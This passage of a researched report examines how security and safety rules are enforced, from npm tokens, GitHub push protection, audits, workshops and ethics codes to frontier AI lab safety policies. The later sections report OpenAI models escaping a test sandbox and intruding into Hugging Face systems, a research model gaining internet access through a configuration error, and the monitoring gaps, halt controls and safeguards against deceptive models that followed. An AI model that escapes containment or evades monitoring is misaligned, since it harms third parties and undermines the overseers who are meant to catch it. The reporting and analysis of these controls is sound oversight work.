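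npm has been closing this gap in stages. On 19 May 2026 it cancelled every publishing token that skipped two-factor login, and some automated releases failed until maintainers replaced their tokens, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Since the end of July, new tokens of this kind can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for stopping them from publishing directly.

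*Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reported that maintainers broadly supported the reforms but worried about their automated releases. One alternative is "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts a short-lived credential from a project's approved release system, so there is no lasting token to steal. Over 20 percent of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 were published this way. Another is to have a program upload the release and a maintainer approve it with a second factor. This stops a thief who has only the token, but a maintainer who approves every release without checking it could still let malware through.

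### Push protection

Programs use passwords and keys to connect to other services, and engineers sometimes leave these secrets in their code. Deleting a secret later doesn't fully remove it, because the project's history keeps the old version. One developer interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* (2022) said this happens "four or five times a year".

GitHub's push protection checks code as an engineer uploads it and refuses the upload if it recognises a secret. GitHub turned it on by default for public projects in 2024. The engineer can remove the secret or override the block by giving a reason, such as a false alarm or use in testing. Giving the reason "I'll fix it later" leaves an open alert on the project. Organisations can also require a designated reviewer to approve overrides, as GitHub's *About push protection* explains.

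GitHub says its push protection blocks several secrets every minute. Even three a minute would be about 1.6 million a year. The effect of this block is easier to establish than that of the other measures, because the engineer was already uploading the secret when GitHub stopped it. But the engineer may then have overridden the block, and some of the secrets were probably fake. GitHub also counted over 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, so the block doesn't catch most of them.

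GitHub shows organisations their own override counts but doesn't publish an overall rate. The best substitute is a study of a similar block at an unnamed American software company. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) covers a year in which developers made 18 million uploads and received about 142,000 warnings, or one for every 127 uploads. They removed the suspected secret in 26 percent of cases, abandoned the change in 22 percent and overrode the block in 51 percent.

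Many of these overrides were reasonable. Of 113 developers who answered a survey shortly after overriding a warning, 50 said the flagged text wasn't a real secret, and seven said it had already been in the code. But at least 41, or 36 percent, said the secret was real. If that share holds for all overrides, nearly one warning in five ended with a real secret in the company's shared code. The true figure could be higher, because developers in the pilot surveys worried about being blamed.

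Sixteen of the 41 did not intend to remove the secret. One said it was "an actual credential, but only for unit test purposes". Others thought the secret protected nothing important or would soon expire. Among those who planned to remove it later, some cited deadlines or the risk of breaking another team's service.

Complying also took more work than overriding. Developers who removed the secret averaged 6.6 upload attempts, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time override. A fifth of the developers who received warnings were responsible for 85 percent of the exposures. Rahman and colleagues suggest that some of this group may have worked more with files that contain secrets. The company ran later scans to catch real secrets that developers had let through.

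Developers may override GitHub's block less often because its scanner produces fewer false alarms. In a comparison GitHub cites, 75 percent of its scanner's findings were correct, compared with 46 percent for the next best tool. But the comparison covered all findings and didn't measure how engineers respond when a deadline is close.

Blocking new secrets doesn't remove the ones already in the code. GitHub reports that a scan of its own code found over 20,000 suspected secrets in more than 15,000 projects. It turned on push protection everywhere and prevented teams from switching it off, then took nine months to clear the backlog. About 18,000 of the suspected secrets were harmless and came from just five projects. For the rest, people often had to find out who owned a key and whether replacing it would break anything.

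Secrets also leak through places the block doesn't cover. Until 2026, developers at some companies could upload a secret to a personal copy of a project even if the block would have stopped it in the original, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026). GitHub (2024) found over 100,000 secrets outside code, in places such as discussions and wikis.

### Where blocks don't work

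A block works only if software can recognise the violation. Many access keys have a distinctive format, but an ordinary password can look like any other word, and GitHub calls passwords "notoriously difficult to detect". Requirements that depend on judgement are even harder to check automatically. For example, the code for emailing adverts to patients looks the same whether or not the patients agreed to receive them. A company could make its email system refuse to send an advert without recorded consent, but somebody would still have to decide which messages count as adverts.

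Software can sometimes check whether something is present but not judge its quality. A block on web pages with missing image descriptions, for example, would still allow pages with useless ones.

Even a perfect block prevents only one kind of fault. An engineer can write a Rust program that stores passwords with MD5, and it will still compile. Two-factor login confirms who is publishing a package, but a publisher with a valid security key can still release dangerous code by mistake or on purpose.

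Somebody also has to impose the block and accept the complaints. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) covers 25 registries and similar services, a few of which have no accounts to protect. Of these, only PyPI and NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's programming tools, require all users to log in with two-factor authentication. The developers of crates.io, the registry for Rust packages, have discussed refusing logins from GitHub accounts without it, but haven't done so.

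PyPI was also cautious at first. In 2022 it planned to apply the rule to only the top 1 percent of projects, partly because it feared that a small group of volunteers would have to handle too many support requests. It extended the rule to every maintainer after it received money to hire a security engineer and GitHub announced its own mandate.

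## Training, codes of ethics and AI documentation

A tool can't block every unsafe decision, because many requirements depend on an engineer's judgement. Companies therefore also use audits, training and codes of ethics to try to change what engineers know and care about. AI teams often have documents to fill in as well.

### An audit that left feature development alone

*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) followed a development group of about 15 people during and after a visit from outside security consultants. The consultants attacked the group's product, reported the weaknesses they found and gave a training course. Their job was to challenge the developers and teach them about security, not to advise them on how to organise their work.

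The developers gained a better understanding of security and dealt with the reported weaknesses. But they did this as part of their existing routine for stabilising the product, and kept developing new features as before.

Suppose the consultants discover that a customer can see other people's invoices by changing a number in the page's address. The group fixes the invoice page. Two months later, someone adds a receipts page with the same fault, because the group doesn't routinely ask who should have access when it plans a feature.

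Poller and colleagues found that security didn't become routine because the group was under pressure to add features and its procedures had no place for a general goal like "improve security". Türpe and Poller (2017) describe a similar problem with Scrum, a popular method in which a team works through a prioritised list of tasks in short periods. Scrum suits explicit requirements with an obvious business value, but customers often take security for granted and don't ask for it. A team can add a reported weakness to the list as a task, but it can't list the habit of building every feature securely, and fixing bugs doesn't replace that habit.

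Members of the group agreed that they needed to change, but they defended the structure that kept them from changing. They may have had good reason to defend it, since it also let them finish their features.

Other audits have had similar results. *First-time Security Audits As a Turning Point?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2016) is a year-long study of how a team at a major software vendor responded to a test of this kind. The developers became more aware of security, but lasting change was difficult, partly because security was nobody's dedicated role. In another project, with 37 participants, a single test and workshop achieved little, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. These are a handful of cases without comparison groups, so they can't show how often audits fail to change routines.

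### Six hours of workshops

Weir, Becker and colleagues had more success with a different approach in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*. They first interviewed 15 specialists who help developers with security. Most thought that developers had to want the change, and one said that telling a team "you must do it this way" would never work.

The researchers then designed about six hours of workshops, spread over three months, and tried them with three teams. Each team started with a game about security decisions. Next, the developers listed who might attack their product and how, an exercise called threat assessment. Monthly meetings were meant to keep the developers thinking about security. The facilitator wasn't a security expert, so most of the ideas had to come from the developers. The programme took about 15 hours of the facilitator's time and between 24 and 58 hours of each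 team's.

Team A, at a company of about 50 people, made software that handles sensitive management data. Team B was a tiny non-profit that gives young people work experience in programming. Both teams made several changes, and Weir and colleagues interviewed the teams' leaders again after a year.

| Change | After a year |
|---|---|
| Team A: automatic check for known flaws in other people's components | Still in use |
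| Team A: studying ten common types of weakness, one at a time | Dropped |
| Team A: a secret "saboteur" who plants flaws for reviewers to find | Dropped |
| Team B: threat assessment at the start of a project | Still in use |
| Team B: a security item on the code review form | In use |

The changes that lasted were a fixed part of each team's work. The component check ran whenever Team A built its software, and Team B's reviewers had a checkbox to tick. In its study sessions, Team A found problems that nobody had time to fix. "We didn't have the bandwidth on our road map," the team's architect explained. The saboteur exercise ended after someone accused a colleague of sabotage over a genuine mistake.

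Even the component check didn't lead to full compliance. Team A had never had every component pass, and other pressures determined whether it replaced a flawed component in the next release or the one after.

The evidence doesn't prove that such workshops improve security in the long term, although Weir and colleagues say it does. Nobody inspected the code, and there was no comparison group. Team A's customers asked searching questions about security before every purchase, so the team might have kept the component check without any workshops.

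Team C, at a large multinational, already had good security practices and made no identifiable improvements, though its members said they talked about security more. After a year only one of the people originally interviewed still worked there, and the researchers got no reply to their requests for an interview. Training is lost when a team's members leave unless they have passed it on, as Team B did by making security training part of the induction for new students.

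### Persuading the people who set priorities

A product manager or client usually decides how developers spend their time, so an engineer who comes back from a course with ideas still has to persuade that person. Poller and colleagues concluded that a successful programme would have to examine the business value of security. In *Incorporating software security*, Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) tested a programme that did this with 88 developers in eight organisations.

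The researchers kept the game and the threat assessment and added a third workshop, in which developers worked out how fixing each threat would benefit the business. Together, the workshops took about five hours. Staff from each organisation ran them after one or two hours of training.

Two researchers read interviews from before the workshops and about three months after the start, and scored how far each group had adopted two practices. A practice got 0 if nobody mentioned it, 1 if the group was aware of it, 2 if it had plans, 3 if it had used the practice, and 4 if it used the practice in each new project. On average, the groups rose by 2.1 levels for involving product managers in security decisions and by 1.6 for threat assessment. Four groups improved notably on the first practice and two others improved somewhat. Four groups that hadn't been assessing threats began to do so. (The paper's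 conclusion says that five improved notably, but the detailed results name four.)

The scoring probably exaggerates these gains. To avoid leading people, the interviewers didn't ask directly about either practice, so a group that already assessed threats scored 0 if it didn't mention this before the workshop. After a workshop on threat assessment, the same developers would be much more likely to bring it up. The researchers also took the higher of their two scores whenever they disagreed. They agreed well on these two practices, but only moderately across all twelve practices in *A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021), an earlier report on the same trials.

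Some changes were concrete, though. One group added a security section to the document it hands over to clients. A web development company began offering clients gold, silver and bronze security packages, based on their answers to ten questions. This made security much easier to discuss and to charge for. But when security depends on a business case, outsiders are protected only as far as somebody is willing to pay. Here the client chooses the package, and if it chooses bronze, the people whose data the website holds bear much of the risk.

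Workshop groups led by line managers rose by an average of 3 levels on each practice, compared with half a level for groups led by developers. This is weak evidence, because managers led only four groups and developers only two. Managers may be better at running meetings, or may have the power to introduce what the group decides. Having a product manager in the workshops made almost no difference to how far groups involved product managers in decisions, but on threat assessment the four groups with one present rose by an average of 2.3 levels, compared with 1 level for the four without.

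In *It's not my responsibility to write them* (2025), 50 people in product management roles wrote requirements for a piece of software. Security wasn't their top priority, but only 10 percent left it out entirely. That is encouraging, because many developers in the Bonn experiments waited for the client to mention security. But a written requirement can still be too vague to implement, like the "access control" requirement in the privacy interviews.

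### Time, money and champions

Training helps if engineers lack knowledge. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 specialists at 12 German companies. Of about 70 mentions of a challenge, only five concerned a shortage of experts or expertise. Seven concerned cost, and six each concerned extra workload, poor processes and lack of awareness. One manager said customers never say they don't need security ("They are not that brave") but then give features higher priority.

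These counts may understate the need for knowledge. The most common single complaint, with 12 mentions, was that security is too complex, and better training might help with that. Ten of the 19 interviewees were managers and only three were developers, which helps explain why costs came up often. But training doesn't give a team more time. Two members of Team A said they found their security education interesting but had no opportunity to practise it at work.

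How a company organises security can also undo the training. Team C's products needed approval from a security team that, according to the developers, gave no guidance and was hard to approach. The security team also kept past incidents confidential, so the developers couldn't learn from them. One participant suggested including security targets in performance reviews, but the researchers didn't test this.

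Some companies appoint a "champion", a member of the development team who also advocates for security or privacy. A champion can raise a concern while a feature is still being designed, which the consultants in Poller's study weren't there to do. A trainer interviewed by Weir and colleagues said, "You need that person in a team, you actually do."

Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 privacy champions for *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*. The champions relied on informal conversations, written guidelines and support from management, and they considered code reviews and practical training more instructive than general awareness courses. They faced conflicting priorities and lacked clear measures of success. Interviews with champions can't show whether their teams build better products than teams without one. Any difference could also arise because teams that already care about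 privacy are probably more likely to have a champion.

A security champion with no authority over the schedule faces the same time limits as everyone else. The architect who sent Team A its weakness of the week did much of a champion's job, but the exercise still stopped when the schedule left no time for repairs. Poller and colleagues concluded that a whole team should promote security, rather than individuals.

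### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Professional codes of ethics are much cheaper than workshops. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, updated its code in 2018 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code serves that purpose.

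The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

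Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. Topics included collecting user data, being honest with a customer and reporting wrongdoing. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, they could copy company data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The largest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 percent of those shown the code and 50 percent of the others chose the same action. One gap of that size among 11 questions could easily be chance, and students chose that action at nearly the same rate in both groups (45 and 47 percent).

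Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when they detected an official test. The published counts imply that 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals would have built such software. Among professionals, 43 percent of those shown the code of ethics would have built it, compared with 38 percent of the others. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 percentage points, so reading the code of ethics might have reduced willingness to cheat by as much as 13 points or increased it by as much as 24.

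The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic effect but could have missed a useful one. The other group had just read that their employer valued strong ethics, so if a general reminder has some effect, the code would have had to add to it to make a difference. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. For example, only one of 34 students without the code would have taken the data home.

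McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and two in which having a code made no such difference.

### What written scenarios leave out

Scenarios let researchers give everyone the same dilemma and change one thing at a time. They can't do that with real misconduct, which people hide. McNamara and colleagues first tried asking software engineering researchers about their own ethical decisions, but some couldn't remember any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them.

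But the participants only said what they would do, and they risked nothing by saying it. At work, refusing to build a feature may mean an argument with a manager or a missed bonus. Scenarios also state the dilemma openly, so they couldn't have shown what happened in the health app experiment, where developers built an advert function without checking for consent because they didn't notice the problem or thought it wasn't theirs. A forced choice between two actions also leaves out what many people would do first, such as asking a colleague. Volkswagen's engineers objected to management but didn't go to the authorities.

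A code may also help in ways that don't show up after one reading. McNamara and colleagues note that a code can give an employee a reason to refuse an order. That would matter only in a real dispute, and probably only if managers took the code seriously. The experiment is better evidence against the common practice of sending employees a code and assuming they will act on it than against codes in general.

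McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers about notorious cases such as the Volkswagen scandal, and one result hints that this might work better. When the researchers later asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the scandal. None of the 19 had chosen to build the cheating software, while about a quarter of the other students had. But students who follow such news may be more conscientious anyway. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants about the scandal.

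### Fairness checklists and model cards

AI teams have their own principles, which are often even harder to turn into code. "The system should be fair" doesn't specify which groups of users to compare or how large a difference in errors is acceptable.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Fairness work often depended on ad hoc efforts by individual advocates, much like the champions above. A checklist could give these advocates a formal process to point to when a colleague wanted to skip a step. Madaio and colleagues warned that teams may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs, and that its success depends on the organisation's culture. They didn't measure whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems. In the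 code review experiment, a security checklist added little to a plain instruction, but participants worked alone, and a fairness checklist is partly meant to get a team talking.

The best-known type of document in AI development is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short standard description of a trained model, including what it is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it shouldn't be used.

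Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. The cards are therefore more useful for reproducing a model than for learning when it fails. Developers could describe the training from memory because they had just done it, whereas evaluating the model for different groups would have meant more work. Admitting a limitation might also put off users.

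Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards, though the link was only moderate. If better cards do increase downloads, developers have a selfish reason to write them. But the researchers wrote these cards themselves, so the trial can't show what would persuade developers to do so.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) worked on that problem in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They built DocML, a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in a model card, particularly its ethics sections, while they are developing the model. A laboratory study suggested that DocML improved documentation. Like the CodeA11y assistant for accessible web pages, it puts reminders where people are already working. Data scientists can still respond to a reminder with an uninformative sentence,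 so better documentation doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

### Before or after the decision

The effect of a question can depend heavily on when it is asked. Suppose a team building speech transcription software is asked at the start which accents it will test. It can still collect recordings from Scotland and Nigeria. If the question first appears on a model card the day before release, the author will probably write "not evaluated" or leave the space empty, because testing then could delay the release and a bad result might mean retraining the model.

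A document written afterwards can still protect people if somebody reads it and can act on it. A hospital might see "not evaluated" and choose another product. *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) tested the effect of reading a datasheet, which is like a model card for a dataset. Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while working with it. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small, and as the health app study showed, people who notice a problem don't always fix it.

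Team B's developers wrote a threat assessment at the start of a project, when they could still change the design, and reviewers later checked the code against it. A model card could work the same way if the team drafted its limitations section before training and a reviewer compared it with the test results. The reviewer would need the authority to delay the release. British auditors had some of that authority over accessibility statements. Most of the statements were incomplete until the auditors sent reports and reminders. Hugging Face, by contrast, lets developers publish a model without a card.

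## Safety policies at frontier AI labs

Besides model cards, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety rules for themselves, known as frontier safety policies. Each policy sets out how the company will test its most advanced models and which safeguards the results will require. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had such a policy.

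### From a capability threshold to a decision

The policies deal with severe harms, such as an AI model helping somebody make a biological weapon. A company can't wait for the first disaster before improving its precautions, so it sets capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do for the usual precautions to no longer be enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI doesn't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. For hacking, Fortune (2026) describes the Critical level as the ability to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance.

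Suppose a company is training a model that may be unusually good at hacking. Some of its engineers write tests, such as breaking into a practice network, and give the model suitable tools to attempt them. If the results show that the model has crossed a threshold, other engineers build the safeguards. They might add filters that block hacking requests, or better protect the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy it. Colleagues then attack these safeguards to see whether they work.

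Senior people make the final decision on safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Engineers supply most of the evidence but don't decide what to do about it. They can still greatly affect the outcome, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the policies share, including an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate what they can do and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

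Anthropic's current policy relies less on fixed triggers. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the models it has deployed. Several of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which nobody can check the way an accessibility scan checks the contrast ratio of text on a web page.

### A company's compliance and an engineer's

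A company can comply with its safety policy even when an engineer doesn't. If the policy requires tests every six months and an engineer quietly skips the most tedious one, the company may still publish its report on time. A company can also break its policy when every engineer has finished the required tests, if executives release the model without waiting for the results.

Nearly all the public evidence is about companies rather than individual engineers. Nobody seems to have published data from an AI lab comparable to Facebook's fix rates or the Bonn password scores, such as how often engineers skip a required test or override a safety warning. Labs presumably have some of this information in their logs.

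### What companies disclosed and what they promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the largest study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It covers eight commitments, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described.

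The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Companies did especially badly on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Three questions about model weights covered whether the company had suitable security practices, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on who could access the weights. The 16 companies could earn 48 points in total and averaged 17 percent, so they earned about eight. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, or about 53 percent of the 15 available to them.

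A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scores also have no baseline, so a company that already ran a reward scheme for reporting security flaws before 2023 would get the same point as one that started a scheme because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed after making a commitment.

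*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve safety policies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so the low scores aren't only due to an unrealistic standard.

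This rating measures what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect what the companies do. A careful company with a short policy would score badly. The policies have also changed since the rating, so the scores are a better guide to how such policies tend to be written than to how the companies rank now.

Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company can follow its policy without ever pausing. Many also leave unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's described anything like a dedicated executive for risk.

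### Late tests and a rewritten policy at Anthropic

In October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed four shortfalls, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without changing the policy. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as giving it several attempts at a task.

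Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are a more serious failure than the three-day delay, because testing without them can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20 percent of its attempts. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An attacker can keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt may greatly understate the danger.

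In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. For the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps. Relaxing a rule isn't always a mistake. Boogerd and Moonen found that most of the coding rules they studied weren't worth enforcing. They could compare each rule with recorded faults, but Anthropic had no comparable record of disasters, and it was judging its own rules after breaking them.

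On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

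That argument may be right, though it is hard to test. But competition was not new in 2026, and a promise to halt is most useful to outsiders when the lab has the most to lose by halting. Other labs moved in the same direction. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

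Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay in training its latest model, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in releasing new advanced models to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026).

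So a company may pause even when no rule requires it to. But "satisfied" isn't measurable, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether Anthropic should have stopped sooner or resumes too early. The roadmap goals are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal on internal red-teaming with a target date of January 2027 and marks it as completed in October 2026.

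### Two readings of one rule at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having High capability for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy, and therefore California law. The group said OpenAI had left out required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators or hiding what it can do.

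The Midas Project read the policy as requiring the safeguards for any model with High hacking ability. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, since an earlier and weaker model had already done very well on tests of autonomous work.

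OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage unprompted. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the safety report for the model in dispute, and the clarification would have been more convincing if it had come before anyone knew the test results. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when its policy could be read as requiring an update before the company replaced a test. Anthropic listed that case among its shortfalls.

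An engineer at OpenAI would have had the same difficulty as the developers asked to put "access control" on a database table. Nobody could have said whether the work was finished unless they knew which interpretation applied.

### Incidents, pauses and halt orders

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop such attacks to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED.

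Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring were part of the problem. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after the incident. It uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

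OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Engineers would find this much easier to apply than "pause as appropriate", because it specifies a time limit and what to do if they are unsure.

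The system was tested soon afterwards, on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The 30-minute rule covered only the most serious alerts, so it may not have applied here. If it did, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

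This is one of the few public examples of how people at a lab respond to a safety alert. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage system. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
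| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet and company systems | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Outside people and organisations | Training the model to behave as intended, filters, investigations afterwards |

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. Once somebody gives a halt order, a central system called Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. It works even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it, as 日本時事新聞 explains. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models also stop. This is a secure default like those that worked for Android and PyPI, but it can't shorten the time people take to decide on a halt, which was probably most of the delay in September.

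EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. OpenAI also wants researchers to justify a training run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that they do this with structured safety documentation modelled on the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, but even a simpler document could affect the decision to continue a run if the run can't continue without it, unlike a model card filled in the day before release.

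It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on Critical models. By 7 August, it had determined that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. According to Fortune, the policy requires OpenAI at this point to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and tests under its strictest controls. It could argue that it had specified the standards and that the remaining work met them. In July, some safety experts had suggested that the models in the Hugging Face incident might have reached the Critical level, in which case OpenAI acted late.

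California has since sued OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that the company put growth ahead of safety, knowingly developed its models without adequate monitoring, and withheld information about other incidents. The case could make public internal records showing what individual engineers knew and did.

For now, outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

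### Reporting a breach from inside

Engineers are often the first to know that a test was skipped or a safeguard doesn't work. Anthropic has a channel solely for reporting suspected breaches of its safety policy, and says it has other policies for other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and some of Anthropic's research partners seem to be covered too. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has analysed the channel.

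In 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help with unclear cases, such as replacing a test that the policy names. But in the health app experiment, only four of ten developers consulted the privacy expert available to them, and asking about your own employer's misconduct takes more courage. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports it receives. A low number could mean that there were few breaches or that people were afraid to report them.

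At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about the proposal, the Safety Advisory Group decides. That group also advises on safeguards, so it may have to decide whether to disclose the failure of safeguards it recommended.

In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful or unlawful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's AI law, SB 53, already gives some protection to employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger.

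### What now binds the labs

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must include how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

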